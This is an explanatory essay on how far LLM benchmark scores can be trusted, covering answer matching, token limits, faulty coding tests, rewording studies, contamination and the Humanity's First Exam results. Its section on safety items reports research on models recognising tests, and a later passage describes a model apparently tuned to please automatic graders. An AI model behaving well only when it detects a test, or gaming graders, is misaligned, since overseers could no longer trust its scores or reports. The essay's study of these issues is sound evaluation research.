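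But the people in these studies also graded by comparing responses with the stored answer. Their agreement with the matcher is good evidence that it applies the answer key as a person would, but it is no evidence that the key is right or complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders who rely on a stored answer mark down correct answers that the stored one leaves out.

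Many questions also don't work without their options, either because the options show what kind of answer is wanted or because the question has several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed these questions, which made up more than half of the total, and the remaining set had a larger share of science and mathematics. The method doesn't suit translation, summaries or programming, and they didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

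For questions with one short answer, answer matching still seems clearly better than multiple choice for measuring what a model can produce. Multiple choice remains a fair test of choosing, which is sometimes the real task, as when a doctor asks a model which of four listed drugs is safe to combine with a fifth.

### Safety items that look like tests

An item's format can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. This matters most for safety, because a safety score is supposed to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. If a model refuses harmful requests only when they look like test items, its refusals show only how it behaves in tests.

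Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Of the models, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

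Much of the apparent ability to tell tests from real requests was recognition of the format. The best score fell to 0.622 when the dataset also included tests that looked like casual requests and real requests that looked like benchmark items. A version of Gemma 2 that had scored 0.676 fell to 0.508, almost exactly chance.

Some commercial models are getting better at recognising tests, but what they write unprompted is a poor guide to how often they can do so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), says it withheld the full results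 of one set of safety tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as tests.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

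Nayan and colleagues also varied what they told 35 models about a harmful request. The models complied 18.0% of the time with no added framing, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Either statement may simply have made the models more cautious, so the drop under the grader warning doesn't necessarily mean that they behave better when they think they are being assessed.

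A model's score may also depend on what it takes the test to be about. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. A model could therefore look less safe on a safety item that resembles an ordinary capability test, and safer on one that is obviously about safety.

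## Whether low scores show a missing capability or an obstacle in the test

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular test. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would wrongly suggest that they knew no words. The same problem, Messick's irrelevant difficulty, affects language models.

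### Extra task demands

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are unrelated to the competence being tested. Task demands differ from difficulty. In the problem about Maya's pencils, larger numbers would make the arithmetic harder, while the story adds a task demand because the model has to understand it before it can calculate.

Such demands hurt younger children's performance more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the same is true of weaker models. They tested 13 open models of very different sizes in four areas, using a more demanding and a less demanding version of the same test.

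| Area | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the right digits a higher probability than the wrong ones on a list |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Last word of a passage | Predict it in reply to a question about what comes next | Predict it directly after the passage |
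| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap mostly shrank as the models got larger. In one family, Pythia, the gap stayed roughly the same across model sizes when the models had to write answers instead of choosing them. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

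The trick questions are weak evidence for hidden competence. A model that guesses between two answers gets about half of them right, but it will hardly ever write the correct price by luck, so it scores much higher on the two-answer version even if it has no hidden competence. The word predictions are much better evidence, because both versions measure the probability of the same word and guessing can't help with either.

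These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been further trained to follow instructions. Newer models have less trouble working out what a question requires, but recent work has found other obstacles that can lower their scores, sometimes by a lot.

### Answers that stop too early or go unrecognised

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may produce per answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and changed only this limit.

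| Limit in tokens | Correct | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Someone who saw only the first row would think that the model couldn't do grade-school mathematics. The software can easily detect this obstacle by counting the responses that hit the limit. Raising the limit further, to 4,096 tokens, didn't improve the score, so the remaining 7% of errors need another explanation.

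A complete response still earns credit only if the scoring program finds the answer in it. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem and ends with "Maya has 69 pencils left of the original 84." A program that takes the last number reads 84 and records a mistake. Verma applied three rules for extracting the answer to the same set of responses. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases like "the answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it picked up numbers from the middle of some calculations.

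The scoring method can also lower multiple-choice scores. Instead of reading the model's written answer, some testers compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D at the position where they expect the answer. On MMLU, a larger Qwen model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers but 21.1% by this method, below the 25% expected from guessing, because its replies in a chat format didn't reliably begin with the letter. The gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

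### Too little room to reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tight token limit may leave no room for the answer. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

Token limits can also lower the scores of leading models, even when the limits are large. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam by an average of 11.9 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, going from 1 million to 10 million increased them by 11.7. But larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and on HealthBench, a medical one. A small budget is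 therefore unlikely to explain a low score on HealthBench, at least when models are run this way.

Longer reasoning explains only part of the gains on the first two benchmarks, because models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and needed only one correct answer for full credit. In half of the attempts, they were also told after each submission whether it was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

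On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A tight budget can therefore hide more of what a stronger model can do, whereas Hu and Frank found that task demands hide more of what a weaker model can do. Both findings are plausible, since a weak model is more likely to have trouble with the instructions and a strong one can make better use of a larger budget.

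### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

Three bad scripts passed every test in an APEX-SWE task, but coding tests can also fail good programs. According to VentureBeat, the startup Datacurve audited 30 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. It ran ten model configurations on them three times each and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. In one case, the original programmer had reorganised a private helper function. A model correctly solved the problem by writing the same logic directly where it was needed, but failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the original programmer's version.

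VentureBeat reports that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, and that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These figures fit together only if both percentages are shares of all the solutions reviewed. In that case the tests lowered the average score by 24 − 8.5 = 15.5 points. If they are instead shares of the correct and the wrong solutions, a model that really solves a share t of the tasks would score

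0.76t + 0.085(1 − t),

which is lower than t only when t is above about 26%. Weaker models would then get scores that are slightly too high, and a model that really solves 70% would score about 56%.

Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark at the time and used a language model as the judge, so somebody else should check these rates. It also noticed a subtler obstacle in SWE-Bench Pro's instruction not to modify the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in only 28% and 18% of their attempts there, compared with over 80% on Datacurve's benchmark. Programmers who test their work usually catch more mistakes, so the instruction may well have prevented some correct solutions.

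### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about misleading failures began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

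Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight or nine disks for the Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

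*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the model Claude Opus, attributed the low scores to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the scoring program still counted attempts at these puzzles as failures. Long Hanoi solutions may also exceed the 64,000-token limit. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. In a replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

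The objection about River Crossing is correct, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. However, with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves, and an illegal move is an error, not a shortened answer. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

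Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that its total length couldn't matter, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves but leaves little room for mistakes. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

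Scores can also collapse suddenly without a fundamental barrier. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes N moves with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi with six disks 53% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time and with ten disks almost never. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures on lengthened versions of simple tasks come from execution slips, not from an inability to reason. It also reports that the slips aren't independent. Models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes, although reasoning before each answer reduces this effect.

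If slips are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. For each move, the system asks a model for the next step from the current position, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

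pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of getting all the moves right is about 99%. This shows that the individual moves were well within the models' abilities. The success came partly from how the system's designers divided up the task and arranged the voting, so it isn't evidence that a model could do the whole task alone in one answer.

Voting works less well on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models almost always got most moves right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few moves, so voting tended to choose a wrong move there. Output limits can't explain errors on a single move. The errors don't look like a fixed limit on reasoning either, because different models failed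 on different moves, and asking a model to work out the next eight moves together often helped with the hard ones.

Shojaee and colleagues had also given models an algorithm and reported that it made no difference. For Checkers Jumping, though, the algorithm was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. This leaves the whole search to the model, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow instructions that already contain the solution.

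Apple's experiments are good evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of moves in one answer, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

### What a success and a failure each leave open

A tester has to rule out other explanations for a correct answer, such as luck, clues in the options, recall and faulty marking, before treating it as evidence of a capability. In Datacurve's audit, about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes came from looking up the official fix in the project's stored history. To conclude from a wrong answer that a capability is missing, the tester has to check that the item has a solution and a correct key, that the model understood the task and had room to finish, and that the scoring program recognised its answer. For example, nearly every model limited to eight tokens fails GSM8K, whether or not it can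 do the mathematics.

Being sure that a model lacks a capability is harder than being sure that it has one. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under just one set of background conditions. To rule the capability out, a tester would have to show that the model fails under every set, and nobody can try them all.

The possibility of an obstacle shouldn't excuse every failure. Anyone who blames an obstacle should say what it is and what would happen if testers removed it. The output limit was a good hypothesis by this standard, but it turned out to be wrong for eight disks. If the score barely changes after testers remove the likely obstacles, a missing capability is the better explanation.

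Evaluators who remove an obstacle also have to avoid giving away the answer. The Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Answer options raise a similar problem. Hu and Frank think making a model write its answer can hide what it knows, whereas Chandak and colleagues think options give it credit for things it doesn't know. Both can be right about the same gap in scores between the two formats, because recognising an answer and producing one are different capabilities.

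### When the format is part of the target

Sometimes the supposed obstacle is what people want to test. Shojaee and colleagues compare their puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Software could give the answers, but the teacher already knows them and wants to see whether the students understand integration. If the target is carrying out a long procedure unaided, writing out all 255 moves is the task, and a program that prints them doesn't count. But most of those moves add little evidence that a model knows how to solve the puzzle. A program would be better evidence of that, as long as the model hadn't memorised it. "Reasoning" could mean either ability, which is partly why the two sides argued about different things.

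Whether a low score shows a missing capability or an obstacle in the test is often easier to decide in practical uses. If another program has to read the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong format can be useless, and the score should count it as a failure, but only if the item asked for that format. A coding test that requires a particular helper function is unfair when the task doesn't mention it, even if a real project might have good reasons to want it.

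Testers can also report both results. Qwen3-8B's 87.87% is the relevant score for a developer whose software looks for the marker of four hash signs. For a teacher who only wants to know whether the model can do the sums, the 90.37% from the last-number rule is more useful, though even that may be slightly too low.

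## Whether scores survive rewording

A model that works out how many pencils Maya has left should still get the answer if her name is Priya, if the clauses come in a different order, or if the problem appears as a list. It should also solve the problem with boxes of 14 instead of 12, which changes the answer but not the steps. Researchers make variants like these to test whether a model's success depends on following the steps or on the particular text.

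Researchers who reword benchmark items to see whether scores change have to be careful about what else changes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats rewordings as measuring the same thing only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring constant. Replacing the numbers in an item doesn't strictly qualify, because it changes the content, and larger numbers make the arithmetic harder.

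### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep each problem sensible, such as requiring divisions to come out as whole numbers. They then generated 50 variants of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models.

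Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%, although GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were replicating steps from their training data.

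GSM-Symbolic argues in part that scores varied too much. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on sets of 100 variants were more than 12 points apart, even though the variants required the same steps to solve. But random errors on 21% of problems, the model's average error rate, would produce at least as much variation. The expected standard deviation on sets of 100 is √(0.79 × 0.21/100) ≈ 4.1 points, and the reported one was 3.0.

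A more striking experiment added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on problems like this and o1-preview 77.4%. The kiwi mistake does look like a familiar procedure applied without thought. Other items are less convincing evidence of that. In one, the question is how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably suppose the donation was meant to count.

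Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. After accounting for the dependence between variants of the same problem, they found a statistically significant change in score for only 8 models. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. In 5 of the 8, the effect disappeared whenever the worked examples in the prompt used a different style.

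A drop can be real without being statistically significant, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. But this drop is far too uncertain to support a general conclusion about reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, though they doubt that extensive statistical testing would add much.

### How later models fared

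Rewording problems at this level has mostly had little effect on stronger models' scores. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reused the same 100 problems and gave more weight to variants whose text had changed more. o4-mini scored 96.5% on paraphrases and 98.5% on altered layouts, against 98.0% on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.7% and 94.6%, against 94.3%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in words.

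Changing the numbers in a problem still lowers scores more than changing the names. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests grade-school mathematics in many languages, found that new names lowered scores only slightly. When the numbers changed and the problems also contained irrelevant details, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points. *FormInv* (2026) found that models' answers depended more on phrasing when the theorems were harder, and that two reasoning models were the most consistent on the hard ones.

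The losses also depend on the kind of change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop from each kind of alteration. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points to paraphrasing but 6.5 to typos, odd spacing and similar noise. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing and 9.3 to noise. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of AIME problems, in one case by running it vertically. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the text, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

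Small weaknesses can look large when a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every version correctly. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but got the original and every rewording right for only 38.2% of them. A model that failed each of 20 rewordings 5% of the time, independently, would get them all right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, so even slight sensitivity to wording could produce a drop this large.

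Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording, because those models lose far more correct answers than they gain when problems are reworded. But a model that already solves 93% of the problems has many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix, so random errors would produce the same pattern. Rewording sometimes helps, and Phi-4 solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also finds changes in both directions and points out that memorised wording can't fully explain them.

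Neither of these studies can fully separate the effect of wording from chance. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers to changes in the prompt. They call this share an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so it includes answers that might have changed on a second run of the same text. To separate the two effects better, researchers have to run each version more than once.

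### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, do both. Their benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, consists of questions that people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture but still require the same skill at about the same difficulty. More than half the families use images. Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times without tools, and another model compared their answers with the stored ones.

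For the human baseline, four people attempted each original prompt without calculators or web search. They got 90.8% right, typically in about a minute. This score is slightly inflated, because the makers kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original prompt. Across all 315 candidate prompts, people got 80.3% right. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat a prompt.

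The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family, four per prompt, had to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last, with 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the stricter measure.

### One family worked through

Suppose a model gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 of its six attempts right on the four prompts in a family. Its average accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. For the strict measure, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four attempts drawn from the six at each prompt would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, this chance is

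C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first three prompts each give 15/15 = 1 and the last gives 5/15, so the family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or one third. A single slip in 24 attempts has cost two thirds of the credit.

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in some of the families. A model may lack a skill that all four prompts in a family need, or it may keep failing one particular prompt.

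The second explains most of it. On average, the top five had a 95.5% chance of answering the same prompt correctly four times. If failures on the prompts in a family were independent, these models would complete about 0.955⁴ ≈ 83% of the families, close to the actual 85.8%. Errors therefore tend to recur on the same prompt, but a model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely to fail another in its family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt.

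### Separating wording from chance

Two more invented families show how to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. The model gets 18 of 24 attempts right in both, with 6, 6, 6 and 0 right on the four prompts in the first family and 5, 5, 4 and 4 in the second.

| Measure | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Four attempts at the same prompt all correct, averaged over prompts | 75% | 20% |
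| One attempt at each of the four prompts, all correct | 0% | 31% |
| All 16 attempts correct | 0% | 0.05% |

In the first family, repeating a prompt never changes the result, so the model's failures depend entirely on which prompt it gets. In the second, failures depend mostly on chance. Both families get almost the same score on the strict measure, but the single-draw measure in the third row distinguishes them. If the model passed each of the four prompts 75% of the time, it would score 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% on that measure, so a score far below 32% shows some prompts are much harder for the model than others.

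Kelly and colleagues define the single-draw measure but publish no scores for it. Their results for repeated prompts still allow a useful comparison. The table gives the chance that four attempts at the same prompt are all correct, all wrong or mixed.

| Model | All right | All wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
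| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 16.4% | 31.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra almost always repeats its result, so most of its few failures come from prompts it fails consistently. The two weakest models are much less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half came from prompts it passed only some of the time.

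The repeatable failures may not be due to wording, though. In one family about coloured text, the original prompt asks for the second letter of each word, and the variants ask for the third letter, the vowels and the second consonant. Each prompt has its own picture, and one of the pictures may be harder to read. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause, and rewording a question wouldn't make objects such as overlapping keys easier to count.

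### What the strict measure exaggerates

The makers kept a prompt only if some model had failed it, so 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliable the top models are on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after data collection ended, so the selection is less unfair to them, though they may share weaknesses with the older models.

A strict measure also magnifies rare errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Claude refused in 1.6% of its attempts, which explains part of that gap. If refusals and other missing answers had counted as correct, its strict score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Similarly, a grader that wrongly failed one answer in 300, at random, would lower a perfect model's strict score by about 5 points.

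People might not score well on this measure either. Someone who got 90.8% of the prompts right, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time, and that wouldn't show that they can't count mugs. Still, requiring 16 correct answers in a row is reasonable for an automated process in which one mistake spoils the result and nobody checks the steps.

### Absent, or present but unreliable

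Kelly and colleagues think that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability, since in nearly every family the models succeed at least once in 16 attempts. This is weak evidence, because a model guessing at random among four options would succeed at least once 1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99% of the time. With its reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only 37.9% of single attempts right but scored 89.2% when one success in 16 attempts was enough.

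The experiments with reasoning effort are better evidence. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. The model evidently could do those tasks, but needed more reasoning to do them reliably. On vision tasks, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If a model keeps miscounting the same partly hidden objects however long it reasons, it probably lacks a narrower capability, even if it counts fully visible objects very well.

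On the fair-sample view, reliability is part of having a capability. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success but doesn't specify a rate, and 97% may be enough for a pub quiz but far too low for calculating drug doses. An occasional random failure means that the model has the capability to a slightly lower degree. A prompt that it fails every time suggests that the benchmark's makers defined the range of tasks too broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead treats consistency and robustness as separate from capability, and warns that improving capability doesn't automatically improve reliability. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "capability", but calling a model capable because it sometimes succeeds makes the word much less useful to anyone who has to depend on the model.

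The leading models usually fail one prompt in a family and solve the other three every time. If their successes were generally tied to a particular form, as a sceptic could infer from the failed variants, changing the form should regularly cause failures. The sceptic could redefine the form to exclude the failed prompt, but a definition chosen after seeing the results could fit any pattern of answers, as in Goodman's riddle. It would explain the failure only if it could also be used to predict which prompts the model would fail next, as "pictures with overlapping objects" might be.

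On the third view, the answer depends on what someone wants to infer. A person who checks each answer and can ask again may care mostly about single-try accuracy. A company that runs the model unattended is relying on it to succeed every time, and an average of 97% doesn't show that it will. The company needs evidence from repeated attempts at varied prompts like its own.

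## Whether scores survive when memorised items are discounted

Rewording a problem is a poor test of whether a model has memorised it. If the problem about Maya's pencils had leaked into a model's training data, the model might well recognise it with Priya in Maya's place and answer 69 from memory. To discount memory, researchers have to find out which items a model has seen, or change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. They have found many memorised items in recent models, but it is harder to say how those models would have scored without them, and one of the most striking published corrections is easy to misread.

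### How test items get into training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

Test items can enter a model's training data during pretraining or post-training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes four routes. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or it may copy blog posts, teaching materials and solutions that discuss the items. Post-training datasets may include questions much like the benchmark's. A developer may also add the items deliberately to raise a score. Filtering out exact copies doesn't solve the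 problem, because paraphrases remain.

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, for example by generating thousands of similar problems, training the model on the benchmark's answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases in which the items themselves enter the training data.

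Suppose one model has memorised the pencil problem and another has practised on ten thousand invented stories about things in boxes. Both answer 69. If the problem is changed so that each box holds 14 pencils, the first may still answer 69, while the second will probably calculate 83. Practice gives a model a real ability, though perhaps only for stories of that kind. The coding models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had mostly improved at the kind of task in the benchmark.

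Benchmaxxing can leave traces in how a model behaves. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on biology tasks. The model kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent a lot of its reasoning on what the test's author wanted. This suggests that it had practised against automatic graders, but it doesn't show that any particular item had leaked. K3 also did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks, although its coding scores were close to those of the leading models. Benchmaxxing could explain this difference, but so could K3 being better at code than at biology.

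### What different methods can prove

The simplest check is to search for the items online. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows only that a model could have seen the question. They also estimate that such items add about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the share of items found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

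Hiding a wrong option gives better evidence of what a model has memorised. The model is given a question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and has to write the missing option word for word. Six models from 2024 and 2025 did this for 14.2% of the questions on average. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance level at about zero, because a model that was not trained on a question could match the wording of a wrong answer only by luck.

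For some items, though, a model can restore a hidden option without having memorised it. If someone hides the 84 in the pencil problem, a model that has learned how teachers write wrong answers can restore it, because a pupil who forgets the last step gets 84. A fairer comparison would measure how often models restore hidden options in new questions written in the same style, which they can't have seen.

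The study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence because it also counts questions where the model supplied half the words of the hidden option or filled in one missing word in the question, which can often be guessed from context. DeepSeek-R1 never filled in the missing word correctly, while the other five models did so for at least half of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual kind of memory. A fault in how the test extracted the model's answers seems more likely to me, especially as DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in another of their experiments.

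Reciting a complete item is the strongest evidence that a model has seen it before. Earlier researchers gave a model the first half of a test question and checked whether it could supply the rest, but the first half may make the rest predictable. It is hard to explain how a model could write out an entire item that is nowhere in its input, with the original wording and answer, without earlier exposure. But a model that recites nothing may still have seen the items.

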